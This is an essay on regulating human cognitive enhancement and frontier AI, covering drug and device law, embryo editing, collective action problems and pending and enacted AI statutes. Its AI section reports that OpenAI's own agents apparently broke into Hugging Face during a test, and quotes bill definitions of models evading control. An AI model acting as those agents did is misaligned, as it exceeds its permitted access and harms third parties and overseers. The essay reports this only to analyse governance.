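# Can law and professional ethics govern human cognitive enhancement and advanced AI development?

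## What is to be governed, and by what means

Cognitive enhancement and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both add to the intelligence a society can draw on. Cognitive enhancement uses drugs, devices or genetics to raise the mental abilities of healthy people, while advanced AI uses machines to do mental work. Both have drawn calls for regulation, but regulation may fail for the same reason in each case. A student who takes a stimulant before an exam gains most when other students abstain, and a company that trains a more capable model gains most when its competitors hold back. Law and professional ethics are the main means of restraining both.

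### Cognitive enhancement

In *Smart Policy*, the Oxford philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2009) define cognitive enhancement as any improvement in how a person takes in, selects, stores or uses information, whether inside or outside the head. That definition includes schooling, coffee and e-mail. Arguments about regulation concern the term's usual, narrower meaning, which is interventions that improve memory, attention, reasoning or other mental abilities in someone who is not ill.

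The condition "not ill" matters a good deal in law. Medicines regulators approve drugs that prevent, detect, cure or mitigate disease, so a drug that only helps healthy people has no obvious route to approval. Bostrom and Roache observed that, as of 2009, companies had developed every licensed drug with some enhancing effect to treat a particular condition, such as attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), narcolepsy or Alzheimer's disease. They also complained that this arrangement encourages doctors to diagnose ordinary variation as illness, because a diagnosis lets them prescribe a drug. The boundary between treatment and enhancement is not sharp in any case. A drug that preserved a young person's memory into old age could count as either.

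The methods fall into four groups.

Drugs alter the chemical signalling between brain cells. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), for example, slows the removal of the signalling chemicals dopamine and noradrenaline. Pharmacies sell such drugs on prescription for specific illnesses, so a healthy user needs a doctor willing to prescribe them or an illegal supplier.

Brain stimulation passes a weak current or magnetic pulses through the scalp, while implants place electrodes in or on the brain to record or change its activity. Companies sell stimulation headsets directly to consumers, but implants are for patients. Surgeons use them to treat Parkinson's disease, and experimental ones link the brain to a computer. Pew Research Center's 2016 report *Human Enhancement* described a chip that let a paralysed man pick up a glass of water and play a video game. An implant to sharpen a healthy mind remains hypothetical,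 and in Pew's survey 66% of American adults said they would probably or definitely not want one.

Embryo selection means using genetic tests to choose among embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), without changing their DNA. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and computes a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum, S = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. Some American companies sell these scores to IVF patients, and a few include a score for intelligence.

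Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. The usual tool, CRISPR, guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome, where it cuts the DNA. The technique is experimental. Pew Research Center reported that when Chinese researchers tried to make 213 embryos resistant to HIV, only four acquired the change and none survived the experiment. Editing for intelligence is hypothetical because intelligence depends on a very large number of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

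### Advanced AI

Advanced AI is general-purpose AI at or near the frontier of capability, including systems meant to match or exceed people at most mental work. Older texts use the term "strong AI". In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) use a closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for systems that perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones. They contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, but concede that this is a simplification. They also report an argument by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author that no clear line separates the two. This is a problem for legislators, who need such a line, or a measurable substitute, before they can assign duties.

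Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Most writers on the subject have not offered a stricter definition than this informal one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is roughly a human mind running much faster, while a "strongly" superhuman one differs in quality. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the second kind, because a dog's mind that ran for the equivalent of a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

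By late 2026 frontier systems could carry out long technical tasks with limited supervision. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. OpenAI stated in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that, by its own assessment, it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set research priorities.

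### Law and professional ethics

Law creates duties that a state backs with penalties. A prohibition makes an act an offence. Licensing reserves an activity for people or firms that meet a standard. Product approval keeps a drug or device off the market until its maker convinces a regulator that it works and is acceptably safe. Liability lets the maker proceed but allows people injured by the product to claim compensation. A treaty binds states, which must then bind their own citizens and companies. Approval and licensing apply before any harm occurs, so regulators must predict it, whereas a court decides a liability claim after the harm, when it can examine what actually happened.

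Professional ethics consists of the duties a trade or discipline sets for its members. It works through written codes, the judgment of colleagues and, in licensed professions, loss of the right to practise.

Licensing separates medicine from AI engineering. A doctor in the United States needs a licence from a state medical board, and treating patients without one is a crime. The board can suspend or revoke the licence for misconduct, including misconduct that no prosecutor would take to court. A doctor who hands out stimulants to healthy students therefore risks losing the right to practise. An AI engineer needs no licence, and no board can forbid an engineer to train models. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, has a code of ethics and can expel members who violate it, but they can keep working as engineers. An employer can dismiss an engineer, but it also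 profits from the models the engineer trains.

So the strongest sanction in medical ethics is a legal one, because colleagues judge the conduct but the state's control over who may practise gives their judgment its force. Cognitive enhancement by prescription drugs, brain surgery or IVF requires a licensed clinician at some point, which gives a regulator someone to hold responsible, whereas training an AI model requires no licensed practitioner.

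Licensing has gaps even in medicine, because it covers only the acts the law reserves for licence-holders. Bostrom and Roache point to cosmetic surgery, where new procedures can fall outside existing legislation and practitioners with minimal training can offer them, while the public assumes that somebody is checking. They expect something similar could happen with enhancement. A stimulation headset bought online and used at home is an obvious candidate.

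Some arrangements fall between law and professional ethics. Universities have institutional review boards, committees that examine proposed research in medicine and the social sciences before it begins. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal for similar boards to screen AGI research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. A university board would have no authority over a private company, however. They also warn that if developers regard the rules as an annoyance and the underlying fears as overblown, they may follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. On this view, laws depend partly on professional opinion to work, even in an occupation without licences.

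### How the two technologies came to be discussed together

Concern about machines that outthink people is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control (quoted in a timeline by Muehlhauser, 2012, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

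Good did not write about enhancing people, but he believed that the machine's designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He also held that human survival depended on building the machine early. His paper is an odd precursor to the literature on AI risk because it presents the machine as a way to save humanity, provided it stays under control.

Vinge treated both technologies as routes to greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four such routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does the same, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was probably an easier route than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He suggested that a person with a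 doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Vinge did not want less money for AI research, and he expected progress in each field to help the other. He also thought that bans would only determine who reaches greater-than-human intelligence first.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Joy (2000) treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem and called for giving up some lines of research. He feared that people might re-engineer themselves into "separate and unequal species" and so undermine the idea of equality on which democracy rests. More generally, he was concerned about who would hold the new tools. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, often with rare materials, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale,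 and Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough to misuse them.

Joy's argument has held up unevenly. The commercial pressure he described is plainly present in AI. But his central worry was self-replication, which applies far more to software than to a stimulant or an implant. Frontier AI has also turned out to require more than knowledge, because training the largest models takes very large data centres.

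By December 2014, when Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey first appeared online, enhancement had become a possible answer to AI as well as a second source of danger. The survey lists "regulate research" and "enhance human capabilities" side by side as responses to the same risk. Regulation would limit which systems get built, and enhancement would help people keep up with them. Sotala and Yampolskiy count both among the more promising approaches in the medium term. However, the enhancement they chiefly have in mind is mind uploading, the transfer of a brain's information to a computer, which nobody can do, so their support does not extend to pills or embryo selection without further argument.

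Human enhancement and advanced AI can be considered together because they share several features. Both raise the amount of intelligence available, and both give whoever has them first an advantage over rivals. Both are also dual-use, meaning that they serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. An AI system's skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps attackers and defenders alike. On enhancement, Sotala and Yampolskiy note that people who are better at solving problems will also find it easier to develop dangerous technologies. The two technologies differ in how fast they spread. Enhancement proceeds one person at a time, and its genetic forms one generation at a time, while a developer can copy a finished AI system cheaply and run it in many places at once.

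### Rivalry and timing

A positional good is something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. First place in a school class is one example, since only one pupil can hold it however much they all improve. In a collective action problem, each party does best by defecting, though all would be better off if none did. For example, when the front row stands up at a football match, each person behind gains by standing too, and everyone ends up standing with no better view than before.

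Competition for a positional good easily leads to a collective action problem. In a hypothetical case, two equally able candidates want a post worth 10 units to each. The price and side effects of a pill together amount to a loss of 2 units for anyone who takes it. If only one candidate takes the pill, that candidate is certain to get the post.

| | The other abstains | The other takes the pill |
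|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 5 | 0 |
| You take the pill | 8 | 3 |

*Your expected gain, in units*

Taking the pill leaves a candidate 3 units better off whatever the other does, so both take it. Each then ends with 3 units, when both could have had 5 if neither had taken it. A rule changes this outcome only if the expected penalty exceeds the 3-unit gain, that is, if pF > 3, where p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. A severe penalty achieves little when p is close to zero. Shame before colleagues can add to the penalty, so a professional code could work without any court.

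The example's assumption that the pill produces nothing except an advantage is open to dispute. Bostrom and Roache argue that higher cognitive ability benefits society as well as the person who has it, and they cite economic models in which losing even a few points of intelligence to lead in drinking water has significant costs. They also cite experiments in which people of higher ability cooperated more often in games much like the one above. These experiments show only a correlation, so raising someone's ability might not make them more cooperative. Still, the more an enhancement benefits people other than its user, the more everyone loses by restricting it.

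AI poses a similar problem with larger stakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the economist James Miller's argument that the more developers there are, the more likely they all are to take greater risks, since each can reason that somebody else will take the risk first. Miller applies this argument to nations as well as corporations.

Rules also face a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are plain, industries, habits and investments have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 could have predicted that cars would lead to smog and suburban sprawl, and by the time these were obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

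The Collingridge dilemma affects the two technologies on very different timescales. For AI, the interval between "too early to know" and "too late to change" may be short. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an argument by Goertzel and his co-author that governments might not act until some dramatic achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", makes the prospect obvious to everyone, and that full human-level AI could then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating a treaty. For enhancement the interval is long, and the difficulty is waiting for evidence. Bostrom and Roache warn that the side effects of a new drug may be subtle and take a long time to appear, and that laboratory tests reveal little about life outside the laboratory. The wait is even longer with embryo selection, because a child takes some twenty years to grow up and show whether the prediction was right, and clinics can keep treating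 couples in the meantime.

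## The case for governing enhancement by law

Medicine already has regulators, clinical trials and doctors who control prescriptions. Supporters of regulation argue that extending these arrangements to healthy people would be easier than building a new system. Most writers who make this case want people to have access to enhancement, and they see regulation as the way to keep dangerous products off the market and to stop employers or schools from forcing people to use safe ones.

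### Drugs for healthy adults

Greely, Sahakian, Harris and colleagues (2008) made the best-known proposal in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, published in *Nature*. They called for a presumption that mentally competent adults may use drugs to enhance their cognition. They argued that using such drugs is cheating only where the rules forbid it, and that being unnatural does not make the drugs wrong, since houses, clothes and medical care are unnatural too.

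Greely and colleagues took safety, coercion and unfairness more seriously. Regulators approve a drug based on trials in people with a particular illness, and none checks other, "off-label" uses in the same way. A side effect that doctors would tolerate in a patient with severe dementia might be unacceptable in a healthy student. The group therefore wanted regulators to weigh the risks and benefits of enhancement directly, but not to hold it to a higher standard than medicines. They would stop employers and schools from requiring enhancement, except in a few jobs where it greatly improved safety. To limit unfairness, an examining body could offer the drug free to every candidate.

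The 2008 plan by Greely and colleagues needs no new agency. Governments would fund research on who uses enhancement drugs and with what results, professional bodies would write guidelines, and doctors and colleges would inform the public. Legislators would stop treating people who seek safe enhancers as felons, and regulators would let companies market a drug to healthy adults once the companies had supplied safety and efficacy data. In a later essay, Greely again argued for regulating enhancement instead of banning it. Greely and colleagues disclosed that two of them consulted for drug companies. Those companies would gain a large market if the argument succeeded, though that does not refute it.

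Regulators now approve drugs only to treat disease, an obstacle that Bostrom and Roache identified and that the plan would remove. The present system also favours patients who know how to find a sympathetic doctor. It makes almost any risk from an enhancer look excessive, because regulators count only relief from illness as a benefit. Cosmetic surgeons, by contrast, accept some risk for a benefit that only the patient can judge. A regulator could set a limit on risk based on those that adults may already take, such as smoking or mountain climbing, and approve any enhancer that fell below it.

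However, making enhancers safe and legal does not end the competition described in the previous section. If every candidate can have a free pill before an exam, nobody gains an unfair advantage, but a candidate who declines it is still at a disadvantage. Greely and colleagues recognised this as indirect coercion and said policy should discourage it, but they proposed no mechanism strong enough to do so.

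In *Prohibition or Coffee Shops*, the neuroethicist Veljko Dubljević (2013) objected to leaving the decision to doctors, which he considered paternalistic, opaque and largely ineffective. He proposed a detailed alternative in which an existing medicines agency would license companies to sell certain enhancers to healthy adults over the counter. Buyers would also need a licence. To get one, they would pay for a course on the drug's effects, pass an exam and take out extra medical insurance. A yearly medical test would detect abuse, and anyone who failed it would lose the licence. The state would limit profits and tax sales, and would spend the tax revenue first on medical care for the poorest and then on education.

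People of lower cognitive ability are the most likely to fail an exam of this kind, though they may have the most to gain from enhancement.

Dubljević applied the scheme only to extended-release methylphenidate, which the body absorbs slowly. He relied on expert ratings of drug harm from 0 to 3. Ordinary methylphenidate scored 1.32 for physical harm, partly because users can extract the drug and inject it. He set the injection component to zero for extended-release tablets, which lowered the average to (1.2 + 1.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.83. Cannabis scored 0.99, tobacco 1.24, and amphetamine, which he would keep off-limits to healthy people, 1.81. The averages are a crude guide, since tobacco scores lower than ordinary methylphenidate only because nobody injects it, despite scoring 2.9 for the harm of long-term use. Dubljević also cautioned that the experts might be biased.

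International law limits both plans. The United Nations Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 requires its members to restrict amphetamine and methylphenidate to medical and scientific purposes. Selling these drugs openly to healthy adults, as Greely and colleagues wanted, would conflict with it. Dubljević pointed to an exemption for preparations that carry a negligible risk of abuse and from which users cannot easily recover the drug. He thought extended-release methylphenidate would qualify, as long as the state still licensed manufacturers, kept records and punished trafficking.

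### Brain stimulators

The law left a wider gap for devices than for drugs. The most widely marketed brain stimulators apply a current of one or two milliamps, usually for ten to twenty minutes. In the European Union (EU) in 2014, a stimulator counted as a medical device only if its maker intended it for diagnosis or treatment. A company that sold the same stimulator for video gaming had to meet only general product-safety rules, and nobody had to assess it before it went on sale.

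Maslen, Douglas and colleagues (2014), in *The regulation of cognitive enhancement devices*, argued that this made no sense. The current acts on the brain in the same way whatever the buyer's reason for using it, so the risks are similar. Reversing the polarity can impair brain function, and correct use can have drawbacks that are easy to miss. In one experiment they cite, stimulation helped people learn numerical material faster but made their processing of it less automatic.

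They rejected a separate regulator for enhancement as expensive and redundant, because a company selling one device for two purposes would face two sets of rules. Instead, they wanted the EU to add a list of enhancement devices to its medical-device law and judge each device by its risk. A regulator would refuse high-risk devices, such as those likely to cause seizures. A moderate-risk device would need evidence of some benefit, but if reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefit was worth the risk, the regulator would approve the device and leave the choice to the buyer. A low-risk device would need no evidence of benefit. Devices intended for children would face stricter tests.

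Maslen and colleagues defended this freedom by arguing that sick people are vulnerable and may accept whatever a doctor offers, whereas a healthy adult can refuse. On their view, buyers should have more choice as medical need falls. European regulators, by contrast, have tended to reason that a smaller medical benefit justifies less risk. Which view prevails determines whether a product for healthy people faces a looser or tighter standard than the same product sold as a treatment.

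### Gene editing as public health

The economist Daron Acemoglu extended the argument to heritable genome editing in a 2026 newspaper column. He opposed a permanent ban because parents already vaccinate their children and test pregnancies for disease, and he asked whether editing in immunity to smallpox would be so different from an injection. But he saw two important differences. Doctors have more than two centuries of experience with smallpox vaccine, whereas an edit can have unforeseen effects. For example, the edit the Chinese scientist He Jiankui made to protect children against HIV appears to increase susceptibility to influenza and West Nile virus. Vaccines are also available to everyone, while only the rich would have access to editing at first, and they would pass the advantage to their descendants.

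Acemoglu proposed that a public body test each gene edit more strictly than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests drugs and vaccines. Nobody could buy edits privately, and the state would offer everyone any edit that proved safe and beneficial.

Universal access would prevent a genetic upper class, but it would also put pressure on parents who did not want their children edited. The vaccine comparison is weakest for intelligence, because one child's immunity helps protect others from infection, whereas a higher exam score benefits a child partly at the expense of competitors. Acemoglu's scheme could still allow such an edit if someone showed that the wider benefits were large enough.

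### The law in late 2026

American drug law restricts supply more than it addresses enhancement. *Cognitive Enhancements in Human Beings* (Solomon, Noll and Mordkoff, 2009) sets out the main rules. Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, and Ritalin are Schedule II controlled substances, the strictest category for drugs with an accepted medical use. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders that some healthy people take to stay alert, is in the less strict Schedule IV. A first conviction for possessing Adderall without a prescription can bring up to a year in prison. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, because the FDA controls what companies claim for a drug and leaves medical practice to the states. For controlled drugs, federal rules also require that a prescription serve a "legitimate medical purpose" but do not define the phrase, so whether a doctor may help a healthy person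 concentrate depends largely on what the profession accepts.

The EU has closed much of the gap in device law. *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* (Antal, 2025) explains that the Medical Device Regulation now covers equipment that uses electrical currents or magnetic fields to alter brain activity, even when it has no medical purpose. In an implementing regulation, the European Commission (2022) moved these stimulators into class III, the highest risk class, while comparable non-invasive stimulators sold as treatments fall into a lower class. The EU adopted a list, as Maslen and colleagues had advised, but tightened the standard for healthy users, which they had wanted loosened.

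The new rules are neither settled nor fully in force. The common specifications for such products applied from June 2023, with a transition period originally set to last until June 2028, according to Donawa's *EU Commission publishes MDR Article XVI Common Specifications*. After a complaint about the reclassification, the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, proposed that the Commission check whether its evidence on risk was complete and up to date. The Commission agreed to seek an opinion from its scientific committee on health risks, and the Ombudsman closed the case (European Ombudsman, 2024).

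Other rules on neurotechnology deal mainly with privacy and consent. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity, but it does not bind states. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2024 Colorado and then California added neural data to their consumer-privacy laws. These laws restrict how companies may use recordings of brain activity, but not devices that improve the brain's performance.

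Britain and the United States differ most on embryo testing. A British clinic needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and it may test embryos only for conditions that carry a significant risk of serious illness or disability. Choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence is therefore unlawful there, although patients can obtain intelligence scores for their embryos abroad. No US federal law limits which traits a clinic may test for, so American companies can sell these scores openly.

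The United States is far stricter on editing, but it restricts it in an unusual way, through the FDA's annual budget. Anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo must first apply to the FDA to run a clinical trial. Ordinarily, a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Since late 2015, however, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application that involves a heritable change to a human embryo, and the law treats such an application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and no trial can lawfully begin. Privately funded laboratory work on embryos can continue.

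Because the condition is part of a budget, it expires with the budget unless Congress renews it. Congress usually carries such conditions over when it passes a stopgap budget, but opponents could end this one by keeping it out of the next full bill, without winning a vote to legalise editing. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. The need for renewal also gives companies a reason to keep investing, since they can hope that Congress will drop the condition the next year. In September 2026 the head of one start-up hoped to produce enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

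If the budget condition lapsed, the FDA could again examine applications for editing, but it could still refuse every one, so editing would not become freely available. For now, the condition stops the agency from doing the kind of testing that Acemoglu recommends. He names the FDA among the institutions with the relevant expertise, yet it may not consider even an application to prevent a fatal childhood disease.

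Many other countries prohibit reproductive use of edited embryos. Hunt's July 2026 CNN report, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, puts the number with such laws at 70. That matches a 2020 survey of 106 countries by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues in *The CRISPR Journal*, which found that 70 prohibited the practice without exceptions and five more prohibited it with exceptions. But the survey counted guidelines and codes as well as statutes, so it shows that about 70 countries prohibit the practice, not that all of them do so by law.

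### The line between therapy and enhancement

Much of this law depends on separating treatment from enhancement, which is hard to do. Greely and colleagues imagine a patient who admits to not meeting the criteria for ADHD but wants some Ritalin for days when concentration matters. A doctor who thinks medicine exists to heal would refuse, while one who thinks it exists to help people achieve their goals might agree. Implants could blur the line further. Dubljević (2014), in *Autonomy and justice in neuroethics of cognitive enhancement*, discusses a blind person whose visual implant, surgically fitted as treatment, could later be enhanced with infrared or night vision.

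Genetics has similar cases. Hunt describes an experiment in which the biologist Dietrich Egli edited newly fertilised eggs, changing a gene that regulates cholesterol. A child born with such an edit might have a lower risk of heart disease, but would not have been ill otherwise. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics, told Hunt that editing might be defensible for Tay-Sachs, a fatal disease of infancy, but expected "slippage between treatment and enhancement" to follow.

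Maslen and colleagues reply that regulators should stop relying on the distinction between therapy and enhancement and judge products by risk. This works well for deciding whether a device needs an inspection, but less well for deciding whether to approve it, because an acceptable risk depends on the expected benefit, and preventing dementia is a greater benefit than winning at cards. They concede that a regulator may need to know a device's purpose for this reason. The distinction therefore still matters, but as a difference of degree.

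Another reply is that a law can use a list where it lacks a good definition. Britain's regulator approves embryo tests condition by condition, and EU law lists the types of brain stimulator it covers. Officials can apply a list without a theory of health, but they have to keep it up to date. Antal notes that the EU's list omits more recent brain-stimulation technologies. An ultrasound device, for instance, would fall outside the list because it uses neither a current nor a magnetic field.

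Hard cases are a weak argument against having a rule. Legislators set a voting age even though nobody matures overnight. An edit meant to make a healthy embryo unusually intelligent is clearly enhancement, even if one that lowers cholesterol is hard to classify.

### Products and their use

A more serious objection is that approving or banning a product does little to control what people do with it. Ritalin has passed every test that American law imposes, and students still give it to their friends. Solomon and colleagues quote the US Drug Enforcement Administration's admission that young people have "little difficulty" getting the drug from classmates with prescriptions. They also cite a 2005 survey in which 6.9% of American college students had ever used a prescription stimulant non-medically and 4.1% had done so in the past year. In the earlier example of two candidates and a pill, this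 would mean a severe penalty but almost no chance of detection. *Why prohibit study drugs* goes further and argues that prohibition might make no difference to use.

Devices present the same problem. Maslen and colleagues acknowledge that people can build a stimulator from ordinary components, and that their model does not prevent misuse of an approved one. They reply that most people would rather buy a tested device than build one. They also think the lack of regulation misleads buyers into believing the devices carry no serious risk. On this view, a product rule can make enhancement safer without controlling who uses it. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is safety, but such a rule does not help a student who feels forced to keep up.

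Dubljević's scheme is also meant to regulate use, by licensing buyers. He is encouraged by Norway, where smoking fell from about half the population in 1973 to 19% in 2010, after heavy taxes and a ban on displaying tobacco in shops. But the comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is. Norwegian smokers had few cheap alternatives to taxed tobacco, whereas a student whose roommate takes Ritalin can avoid the course, the exam, the insurance and the tax by asking for a pill. Each condition the state adds to the licence gives students more reason to get the drug this way.

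Genetic methods are easier to control at the point of use because editing and selection both require IVF. A country can therefore regulate their use by regulating clinics, at least for patients who don't go abroad.

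## The case for governing advanced AI by law

Supporters of AI regulation think governments can control advanced AI by regulating large training runs, much as they can control genetic enhancement by regulating IVF clinics. Few companies can pay for the chips, data centre and electricity needed to train a frontier model, and a project of that size is hard to hide, so a government knows whom to regulate.

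Supporters also argue that a company that trains a powerful model exposes people to risks they never agreed to, whereas a student who takes a stimulant bears most of the medical risk. OpenAI reported in "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) that a group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the attempt to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, though people who play Russian roulette choose to take the risk.

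Courts could make an AI company pay after a disaster, but no company could compensate the victims of a large disaster. Supporters of AI regulation therefore want companies to have legal duties that apply before any harm occurs.

### An early proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of the argument. It identifies three features of frontier models that make ordinary product law a poor fit: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm; and models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication.

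They proposed that experts and officials write safety standards, that developers register with a regulator and report to it, and that the government make sure developers meet the standards. To ensure compliance, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisor with power to penalise, and a licence required to release a frontier model or even to train one. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Several of the group worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, and the group itself warned that industry might capture the regulator.

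### From training run to penalty

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows in detail how such a regime could work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it has not become law.

The bill uses a compute threshold to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Such a developer counts as "large" if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both tests, a laboratory that raised billions from investors but had no revenue would not count as large, however much it spent.

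Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, which results it treats as too risky and what it does about them. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The company sets its own limits, subject to minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and must keep to them.

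Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The deadline therefore depends on how soon the company notices the incident. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. If the bill had been in force and the attack had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI could have waited until about 23 July to report it.

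Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor to check whether it followed its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor. A very large developer must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and reports to the government at least every six months.

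It is less clear what a verifier should measure. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised this problem at a December panel reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Under the bill, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with anticipated benefits of $300 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected loss would be $100 billion (0.1 × $1 trillion). This is hard to reconcile with the argument from consent, because the people harmed might have received little of the benefit.

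A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

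The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to obtain a license. A large developer must register and pay a fee, but officials cannot refuse it under the registration rules. An AI company could train and release a model unless the government could justify stopping it, whereas a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine.

### The laws now in force or on the way

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for frontier developers, but none requires a licence to train a model. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

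| | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most general-purpose models: technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training data. Models that pose systemic risk: also safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
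| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement filed with the state | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (bill only) | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audit, licensed verifier for the largest developers | Mostly one year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

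Illinois's SB 315 adds something that California and New York lack, an annual outside audit, which starts in 2028.

Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as he introduced it, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier instead of the developer. Victims could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, though a careless verifier could still lose its licence.

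The penalties differ more than the duties. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would hardly matter to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

A law's definitions also affect which incidents it covers. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so it could cover an attack that damaged computers and hurt nobody.

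### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, and much of the federal effort so far has aimed to limit state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

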